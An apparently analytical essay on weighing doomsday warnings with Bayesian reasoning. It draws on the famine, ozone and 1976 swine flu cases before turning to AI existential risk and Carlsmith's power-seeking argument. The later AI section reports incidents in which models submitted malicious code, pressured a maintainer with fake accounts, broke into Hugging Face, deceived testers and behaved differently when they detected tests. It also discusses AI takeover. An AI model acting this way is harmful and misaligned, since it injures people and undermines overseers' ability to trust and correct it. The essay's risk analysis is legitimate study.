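Checks on the mechanism then move P(A). Say that researchers have measured one link separately (a likelihood ratio of 3), that a near-term prediction came true when rival theories said it wouldn't (another 3), and that a different method gave the same answer (1.5). If these findings are independent, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 1.5 = 13.5. The odds that the argument is sound go from 1 to 9 to 13.5 to 9, so P(A) rises to 60%, and the new total is:

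0.5 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.304, or 30.4%

More checks of this kind can't raise the total risk above 50%, which is the risk if the argument is certainly sound. Beyond a certain point, it is more useful to study how likely the disaster is if the argument is sound.

The 1% also needs thought, because the harm can still happen if the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The ozone models of 1984 had the same kind of fault, and the ozone damage was also worse than predicted. When errors could lead to either overestimating or underestimating the harm, the best value for P(X | not A) is usually the base rate of the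 harm, including cases nobody predicted.

### Famine in 1968 and ozone in 1974

The same calculation can be tried on the two warnings whose outcomes we know, using only the evidence available when they appeared. All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

| | Famine, 1968 | Ozone, 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted harm | Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | Serious ozone loss if CFC releases continue |
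| Risk if the argument is sound | 80% | 70% |
| Risk if it is unsound | 1% | 1% |
| Starting P(A) | 10% | 10% |
| Combined likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 9 |
| P(A) after the checks | 12% | 50% |
| Total risk | 10% | 36% |

For famine, continued population growth gets a ratio of 1, because Ehrlich's critics expected it too. The food shortages in poor countries get a ratio of 3. The new wheat and rice varieties get 0.4, because Indian farmers were already planting the wheat.

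For ozone, Lovelock's evidence that CFCs persist in the lower atmosphere and the laboratory evidence for the chemistry each get a ratio of 3. Nobody had yet tested the theory in the stratosphere. If the balloon measurements over the next two years had a combined ratio of 10, P(A) rose to 91% and the total to 64%.

These results look suspiciously good, and the obvious reason is hindsight. It is very hard to choose a ratio for the new seeds while forgetting that they worked. A worried reader in 1968 might have given the food shortages a ratio of 6 and the seeds 0.8, reaching a probability of 28%. A sceptic in 1974 might have given each piece of ozone evidence only 1.5, reaching 15%, and famine would have looked like the greater danger. The exercise shows which evidence mattered, but not that anyone using the formula would have got the right answer. The only real protection against hindsight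 is to write the ratios down before the outcome is known.

### Mistakes in combining the two

One mistake is to count the record twice. A sceptic uses it to set P(A) at 10%, finds that the checks raise the total to 30.4%, and then cuts that figure because "these warnings always fail", even though the 10% already accounts for those failures. A defender makes the same mistake by counting two instruments as independent when they share a design.

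People also treat a persuasive argument as if it had been tested. Suppose a clever reader fails to find a flaw in 90% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones. Finding no flaw then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises P(A) from 10% to only 14%. Getting from there to 60% takes further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, and that evidence generally has to come from outside the argument.

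The opposite mistake is to keep relying on a low base rate after much better direct evidence has arrived. Before the 1987 research flights over Antarctica, someone might have thought that only 1 in 100 environmental alarms rested on a sound argument. If the measurements from those flights were 500 times as likely under the chlorine theory as under its rivals, they should have raised that person's probability that the chlorine argument was sound from 1% to 83%.

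### The threshold for action

Someone can think a warning is probably wrong and still have good reason to act on it. On average, a precaution pays for itself when the probability of the disaster is higher than:

cost of the precaution / loss it would prevent

If a $1 million flood wall would prevent $50 million of damage, it breaks even at a 2% chance of a flood. Any harm a precaution does should also be weighed against the damage it would prevent.

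Acting therefore requires a lower standard of evidence than settling a scientific question. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* also draws this distinction. The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm, but people often forget that this applies only to *cost-effective* measures.

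The same probability can justify one policy and not another. A 10% chance of mass famine was a good reason to breed better crops and store grain, which would be useful anyway. It was a very poor reason for compulsory sterilisation, which was certain to harm the people forced to undergo it. A 36% chance of serious ozone loss was more than enough to justify giving up CFC spray cans in 1974, since pump sprays and roll-on deodorants would do the same job.

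### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and one man died after going on an overnight hike while ill. Tests showed that he and several others had a new virus related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study the government commissioned afterwards, reports that as many as 500 recruits had caught the new virus. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million.

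The price was small compared with that of a pandemic. Hansen and Tickner put the cost of the 1957 pandemic to the United States at $7 billion and that of the 1968 one at $3.9 billion. If vaccination prevented the whole of a loss like that of 1957, the programme broke even at 135 / 7,000, or about 2%. Less generous assumptions raise the threshold:

| Assumptions | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
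| Cost of $135 million, loss as in 1957, all of it prevented | 1.9% |
| The same, but 80% of the loss prevented | 2.4% |
| Cost of $135 million, loss as in 1968, 80% prevented | 4.3% |
| Cost of $225 million, loss as in 1957, 80% prevented | 4.0% |

The 80% is the midpoint of the 70–90% protection that officials expected from the vaccine, according to *The Swine Flu Program* (Ahart 1977), testimony to Congress from the General Accounting Office. The $225 million is a rough total of federal, state and local government spending, including the cost of the lawsuits that followed.

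The government's advisers put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but kept these figures to themselves. At 2% the programme would have roughly broken even, and at 20% it would have saved about eight times its cost. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote of a "strong possibility" in the memo that proposed the programme. Two days later David Mathews, the health secretary, told the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans. Neustadt and Fineberg observe that people had also confused the chance that the virus would spread with the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. Edwin Kilbourne, the adviser most convinced that a pandemic was coming, expected a fairly mild one.

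A programme can beat the threshold without being the best one available. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) did a cost-benefit analysis using a 10% chance of an epidemic. They found that offering the vaccine to everyone was not the best choice, but that a programme for people aged 25 and over was worth the money if more than 59% of them accepted. Their article came out on 30 September, the day before the first injections.

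Another option was to make the vaccine and store it until the virus appeared somewhere else. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked what evidence would make them stockpile instead of vaccinating, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected the idea because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travellers could spread flu across the country faster than that. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended waiting for the same outbreak to develop. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, attributes this policy to the limits of what the WHO's member states could do.

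### What the programme cost in the end

Swine flu never came back. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated by 16 December, when the government suspended the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare illness that can cause paralysis and sometimes death. Vaccinated people seemed to be eleven times as likely as others to develop it. The risk was still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it about 1 in 2 million. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* reports 450 cases among the vaccinated.

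More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation. The General Accounting Office's *Questions on the Swine Flu Program* (1977) adds that health agencies had taken money from school immunisation and venereal disease control. These losses are easy to miss because nobody can say which children went without a vaccine as a result.

The side effect would have mattered little in a real pandemic. Vaccinating all 213 million Americans at that rate would have caused about 107 deaths. The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans, so if the chance of a similar pandemic was about 0.2%, a vaccine that prevented 80% of the deaths would have been expected to save as many lives as it took. But nobody knew about the side effect in March. Alexander argued for caution on the general ground that doctors should hesitate to put foreign material into 200 million bodies. A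 precaution on that scale can turn a tiny unknown risk into hundreds of cases, so it should require a higher probability of disaster than its known drawbacks suggest.

### An alarm based on the record

The swine flu alarm came largely from the record, so it is a poor example of people trusting a mechanism when they should have trusted the record. There had been pandemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so Kilbourne and others expected one every eleven years. Another theory was that old strains return after sixty or seventy years, and nearly sixty had passed since 1918. One adviser summed up the case by saying that a pandemic had always followed a new strain.

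That record was very thin. The major changes in the virus that specialists had in mind were those of 1957 and 1968, and the rule of succession turns two out of two into 75%. New strains that infected a few people and died out would mostly have been missed, though. The Fort Dix virus came to light only because a state epidemiologist bet an army doctor that the camp had a flu epidemic, and the doctor sent samples to a laboratory to settle it. There was also a less alarming class to compare it with. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, mention two cases from 1974 and 1975 in which people caught swine flu from pigs, and the virus didn't spread beyond their families. (Fort Dix was more worrying, because there it passed between people who had not been near pigs.)

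Direct evidence then began to accumulate. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four had minor symptoms. By October nobody had found an outbreak anywhere else. Suppose the chance of a pandemic was 10% in March, and that if one was coming, there was a 70% chance of seeing another outbreak by October. The absence of other outbreaks then had a likelihood ratio of 0.3 and cut the probability to about 3%, close to the break-even point, just as the injections started.

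Nobody had planned for this. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise Sencer for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject it. Making it was urgent because the manufacturers needed eggs, but injecting it could have waited. They recommend asking at the start what evidence would change the plan, and what the new plan would be. Ahart also called for fixed points at which officials would reconsider.

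Sencer and Millar, who had led the programme, still thought in 2006 that overreacting was better than underreacting when lives are at stake, though they accepted that the decision to begin vaccinating deserved serious debate. Hansen and Tickner don't think it was obviously wrong even with hindsight. Both pairs are persuasive about making the vaccine. The case for injecting healthy people in October was much weaker and depended almost entirely on the claim that stored vaccine would reach them too late.

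### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

A false alarm may also make people take less notice of the next warning, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. This effect is hard to study with doomsday warnings but easier with tornado warnings, because forecasters issue many tornado warnings and roughly three-quarters of them are false alarms.

The strongest evidence for the effect comes from Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more casualties in places where a larger share of warnings had been false. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in that share (a typical difference between places) went with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries.

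Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, studied residents of the south-eastern United States and found, by contrast, that the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took shelter. Oddly, people who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter, and their beliefs did not correlate with the true figures. It is hard to see how false alarms could put people off if they don't know how many there have been. However, deaths and injuries are a better measure than people's reports of their own behaviour. The cry-wolf effect is probably real for tornadoes, but nobody has shown quite how it works.

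Fewer false alarms would also mean more missed storms. American forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing a warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, and they now miss more tornadoes and give people less notice. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and missed storms had about equal effects on casualties, so forecasters could not save lives just by moving the threshold. They would need to get better at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones.

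For a large programme, even a slight cry-wolf effect could be expensive. Suppose the swine flu episode made the next vaccination campaign 10% less effective, and there was a 50% chance of needing that campaign. With $5.6 billion at stake (80% of the 1957 loss), the expected cost is $280 million, twice the original budget. Adding this cost to the budget raises the break-even probability from 2.4% to 7.4%.

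We don't know how much false alarms reduce public trust. The Discover article describes a lasting public backlash against flu vaccines, but Neustadt and Fineberg, writing two years after the outbreak, thought the effect on the general public was small. Tornado research doesn't settle the question, because people hear tornado warnings from one source several times a year, while warnings of global disaster are rare and come from many people. It seems reasonable to allow for a small loss of trust. That possible loss is also a good reason to state a probability openly, since someone who said "10%" has less to explain when nothing happens than someone who said "will".

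### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

When Mathews asked how likely a pandemic was, an official told him that the probability was unknown. Mathews inferred that it was greater than zero, which he considered "enough for action if you know in time". Applied as a general rule, this reasoning would justify almost any action.

The threshold formula has the same problem, because the break-even probability keeps falling as the possible loss grows. Suppose a government will pay $10 million to save one life. The deaths of all 8.3 billion people would count as a loss of $83,000 trillion, and a $135 million precaution would break even at a probability of about 1 in 600 million. Anyone who could describe a route to extinction could demand the money, and nobody could show that the risk was below that threshold. Counting future generations lowers the threshold further. Philosophers call an extreme version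 of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger with no evidence persuades you to hand over your wallet by promising or threatening something enormous.

Ord and colleagues' method cannot completely rule out any disaster, so someone might object that it forbids dropping a pencil. They answer that nobody knows of a plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

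This reply answers the pencil example, but with stakes this large the two risks have to cancel almost perfectly. Even a slight reason to think one side is riskier would decide the matter, and people can easily invent slight reasons. The reply works best as a demand for a tested mechanism, since people can usually match an untested story about why an action is dangerous with another about why it is safe.

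Their discussion of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle-smashing machine near Geneva, shows how demanding the method can be. Some people feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. With 6.5 billion lives at risk, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety report had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%, and they thought a figure that low needed its own argument.

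More arguments can provide that reassurance if they are independent. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a billion. The physicists who studied black holes at the collider used three arguments in this way. They argued that such black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't could not lose their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

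Practical limits also help. A government that paid $135 million for every route to extinction with a 1 in 600 million chance would soon run out of money, so it has to rank the warnings, and those with tested mechanisms will rank far higher. It also has to count the harm its precautions might do, as the vaccine's side effect showed. Philosophers still don't agree on exactly how small a probability has to be before people may ignore it, and neither point settles that question.

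Few serious disputes depend on that answer. The objection is strong against someone who concedes that a disaster has a one in a billion chance and relies on the size of the stakes, but it doesn't answer someone with good grounds for putting the chance at 2% or 10%, since people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that.

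## Applying the method to warnings about advanced AI

Estimates of the chance that advanced AI will destroy humanity, or permanently take control from it, range from far below 1% to more than 90%. Sceptics mostly rely on the record of failed doomsday predictions, while worried people mostly argue from a specific mechanism, so both kinds of evidence need checking.

### The record argument against AI warnings

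Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) opens with a list of familiar fears: nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* likens Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich, who thought he had got only his dates wrong. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former Ehrlich supporter, asking how many years have to pass without the world ending before people accept that the reason given for expecting it was wrong.

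Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that an outcome can be easier to predict than its date, just as anyone can tell that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing exactly when. But people have seen plenty of ice melt and have never seen a superhuman AI, so Brand's question still needs an answer. Some worried people have answered it. One wrote in early 2025 that if no AI able to overpower humanity appears within ten years, it will be fair to say they cried wolf. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that if 2028 brings more signs of danger but no actual doom, worried people should suspect that things are less dire than they always seem.

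In *The AI messiah*, Briggs compares the form of AI warnings to that of prophecy. In the discussion under *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, he called the match with messianic stories "at minimum an exceptional coincidence". But he also thought people had underrated Jason Wagner's alternative explanation, that the risk is real but strange, so people describe it with stories they already know. If people tell both true and false warnings as stories about a messiah, the resemblance is not evidence for or against the risk.

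A broader version of the argument is that people always fear new technology, but its examples don't belong in a class of failed extinction forecasts, because the fears on record were of much smaller harms. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once seen trains, electricity and other inventions as "the end of the world". Victorian doctors feared instead, wrongly, that the speed and shaking of trains might drive passengers mad. New Yorkers, with good reason, wanted overhead wires buried after a lineman, John Feeks, died among the wires in public view in 1889.

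Scott Alexander replied to a similar argument about coffee, which kings and queens once feared and which turned out to be safe, by noting that people have also worried too little about some things, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone who cites coffee therefore has to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers. Someone who goes looking for a false alarm will find one whether or not AI is dangerous, so a single example has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Alexander admits that his own side also relies on single examples. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who warns of the danger, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of a way to produce one. Such a story does little more than refute someone who is completely certain.

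Yudkowsky and Soares also pick examples, writing that history is full of ignored risks, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) answers that it is also full of failed predictions, including Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He was about twenty when he wrote this, but it was a false alarm and is a good reason not to accept his probabilities on trust. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* acknowledges reasons to listen to him anyway, since he has probably thought about the subject more than anyone else and he developed many of the first arguments. The Guardian's reviewer adds that a "serial doom-monger" can still be right. Yudkowsky's record should matter less to people who have checked the arguments for themselves.

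### What people predicted about earlier models

Kevin Roose, the journalist who chaired the discussion with Guo, described a different problem. People were starting to ignore AI warnings, he said, because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". That would count against the warnings if someone had predicted that those systems would end it. On the six-grade scheme, the warnings that critics usually have in mind come out like this:

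| Warning | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on its language model GPT-2, 2019 | People might use it to spread false information, so OpenAI should release it in stages | False alarm for GPT-2 |
| Open letter from the Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Companies should stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months | Too vague to grade |
| Statement by the Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Too vague to grade |
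| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, 2023 | AI smarter than people will arrive in 5 to 20 years | Undecided until 2043 |
| The Future Society, a policy group, 2023 | Models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations could threaten humanity if seriously misaligned | False alarm at the lower end |

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model later in 2019 and saw no strong evidence of misuse, so the staged release can't explain why so little went wrong. The Future Society's lower limit was a mistake from the start because companies had already released models above it. But its report proposed rules and made no forecast. Critics often confuse rules with forecasts, but someone who thinks a disaster has a 2% chance may reasonably want rules against it.

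None of the five warnings said that a model then in use would wipe out humanity. In late 2024 a supporter of AI safety asked on Twitter for specific predictions of catastrophe that had failed, and nobody supplied one. The request reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that no such predictions exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares's own forecast is conditional. *Book Review* quotes their claim that everyone will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques. It also quotes their definition of artificial superintelligence as an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They say AI hasn't reached that level, so harmless models don't refute the forecast. But since no model so far could have contradicted it, the lack of contradiction doesn't make it more credible either.

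### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

The failed predictions are one possible class. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for others in which people can count or estimate outcomes. The question was how likely superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at mental work in general, is to cause human extinction by 2070. These are the results for the three main classes over fifty years:

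| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening inventions | How often past inventions that could have looked dangerous caused extinction (never) | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Known extinction risks | Estimates for asteroids, germ warfare, exploding stars and other threats | 0–0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species that died out as a result | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |

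Freitas-Groff also used accidents with existing AI and defects in products such as cars and medicines, two classes that seemed less informative. Estimates across all the classes range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and average about 0.03% or 4% depending on the averaging method. Four choices account for much of that range.

One difficulty is how to count inventions. No invention has caused extinction, so with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior the estimate is 1 / (2 + 2*n*), where *n* is the number of inventions. Counting broad categories (about nine, by implication) gives 5%, while counting each invention separately (about eighty) gives 0.6%. This is the problem of copies again, since it is unclear whether the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb are two tests or one. Freitas-Groff suggests treating the estimates from this class as upper limits, because they leave out everything else we know, such as how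 long humanity has lasted.

The estimate also depends on which species are counted. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans reached them, so if the class contains only humans, the estimate is 50%. Adding the other seven species of great ape, none of which Freitas-Groff knew to have caused an extinction, lowers it to 50% / 8, or about 6%. Including all 450 or so primates lowers it to 0.1%. The 50% is also less reliable than it looks, because a single species caused those hundreds of extinctions, which makes them closer to one case than to hundreds.

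The third choice is how fast an AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to do this damage. At that pace, an AI would do practically none of it within fifty years, but at the pace of its computations, it could do all of it. Freitas-Groff gave the two assumptions equal weight.

The last choice is how to average the estimates. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, while the geometric mean gives very low ones far more influence. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowers the overall average from about 4% to 0.03% without any new information about AI.

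Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss as Pascal's mugging, but that most of the classes don't support a probability of doom above 50%. The classes also suggest that AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people, which makes a large shift of power look much more likely than extinction. People might benefit from such a shift.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

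Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think that exercises of this kind can't work. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail here:

- **Past cases.** Insurers can use the accidents of similar drivers. The extinction of animals, they argue, tells us nothing about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
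- **A theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and government.
- **Judgement.** A forecaster can point to a good record on other questions, but that record says very little about rare events.

They illustrate the last point with two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of showing which forecaster is better using the Brier score, or a hundred million using another common measure. So a person who greatly exaggerates small risks could still have an excellent record.

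They therefore argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a guess, because it owes those people a justification they could accept. They want governments to reject limits on AI development and to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

Freitas-Groff's results support much of this argument, because most of the spread comes from choices that no data can settle. The policy conclusion is less well supported. One reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate it, and thought that policies should also hold up if the risk turns out to be high. A government still has to choose a policy without a probability, and if it does nothing, it is acting as if the risk were below the break-even point. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden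 of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That is a principle about government, and someone could accept it and still think the risk is 10%.

Another reader argued that forecasters on both sides lack a baseline for AI risk. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody deflects it, but AI companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Two people who both put the risk at 5% may therefore be assuming very different amounts of safety work.

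### The links in Carlsmith's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind about the risk. That is less true now, at least for some links in the argument. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain in *unfalsifiable stories of doom* that worried people have no standard argument to answer, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had written one out in 2021, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He gave each link a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. By 2070:

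1. People will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build flawed ones that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth (65%).
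5. This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of these probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%, and the report's reviewers gave estimates from under 0.001% to more than 75%.

Recent evidence supports **Link 1** best. METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported the length of task that models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. This length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would handle a month of full-time work about nine months later. But a good fit to past data doesn't guarantee that a trend will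 continue, as von Foerster's population curve showed. METR's tasks are also largely software problems, many with answers that can be checked, which makes them different from running a company or winning an election. Even so, the estimate of 65% by 2070 now looks too low.

**Link 2** needs less argument, since more than a billion people already use AI. The best evidence against it comes from September 2026, when OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. So a company can hold back a model despite the incentives to release it. But those incentives remain strong, and the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

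**Link 3** is about how hard alignment is, and the shelved model is evidence for both sides. OpenAI had built a model capable enough to sell that reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, as the link predicts. But OpenAI's tests also caught the problem before release.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, offers more encouraging evidence. They set AI agents to work on ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls a prediction from an April 2022 post, supposedly an April Fool's joke, that humanity wouldn't solve alignment "or even try very hard". The part about not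 trying now looks too gloomy. But the agents could reduce those failures because researchers already knew how to measure them, and Carlsmith's argument is mostly about failures that a model shows only when nobody is testing for them.

There is some direct, small-scale evidence for **Link 4**. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reran the scenario and told the model that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Also in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a separate test.

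A sceptic can fairly reply that the institute had switched off the cyber safeguards, that it found no resulting harm, and that the model was pursuing a task it had been given. This is far short of a trillion dollars of damage. Suppose such an incident was 90% likely by now if link 4 is true and 60% likely if it is false. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the reruns, but their output also mentioned being tested more often, so it is unclear how much their behaviour has improved.

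The wide use of AI without a catastrophe is good evidence that present models don't often do enormous damage. It provides much less evidence about the systems in link 1, which nobody has yet used.

**Link 5** has hardly any direct evidence. The third check from the climate example, looking for missing responses, matters most here. People noticed the incidents of 2026, investigated them and changed their plans, the kind of response Ehrlich underestimated. People worried about advanced AI answer that a system cleverer than its overseers would hide its plans until it was too late to respond. Fixing problems only after they appeared would then work no better than it would have for CFCs. Nobody has tested either claim on a system that advanced.

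**Link 6** depends partly on values. Someone who thinks AI systems could be worthy successors to humanity will give it a probability below 95%.

### Which inputs move the estimate

The following figures are invented, apart from Carlsmith's, but each column is one that an informed person might hold today:

| Link | Carlsmith, 2021 | A sceptic | A worried person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 90% | 95% |
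| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| 4. Enormous damage | 65% | 30% | 90% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 10% | 75% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Total | 5.1% | 0.4% | 46% |

The sceptic's and the worried person's totals differ by a factor of about 120, and links 3 to 5 account for a factor of 90. Progress in capabilities, which gets most of the attention, would resolve little of this disagreement by itself. If Carlsmith had been certain of link 1 and changed nothing else, his total would have risen only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Rapid progress matters more if it also leaves less time for safety work, because that raises the probabilities of the later links.

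The record comes in when people allow for the chance that the whole argument is unsound. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a chain of eleven claims gives a risk of 42%, which the writer lowers to 17% after taking other considerations into account. An earlier version had cut the first figure by more than a factor of ten, and the writer now calls that method completely wrong. The new figures are what the combining formula would give if the argument had about a 40% chance of being sound and the risk was otherwise 1%. Other inputs give very different totals:

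| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Risk if it is unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 4% | 86% |
| 42% | 40% | 1% | 17% |
| 42% | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 42% | 10% | 0.03% | 4% |
| 0.4% | 40% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 0.4% | 40% | 0.03% | 0.2% |

The 4% and 0.03% are Freitas-Groff's two averages for extinction. The choice between them matters little if the values in the first two columns are high, but a great deal if they are low. A higher figure is probably appropriate for a warning about a lasting loss of control, since Freitas-Groff's classes give that outcome a higher probability than extinction.

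The record of failed predictions mainly affects the second column. A sceptic who starts at 10% because so many convincing arguments have failed should raise that figure for each link that passes a test, and METR's results are a test of link 1. But if the sceptic has already put link 5 at 10% because people usually find a remedy in time, lowering the second column for the same reason would count that history twice. A worried person makes a similar mistake by treating the Hugging Face break-in and the British incident as two independent confirmations, since both came from models in cybersecurity tests and may have the same explanation.

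New evidence could probably change the estimate for link 3 soonest. Sceptics will have good grounds for a low figure if stronger models behave better even in tests they can't recognise as tests, but the worried person's 80% will look more reasonable if those models behave better only when they detect that they are being observed.
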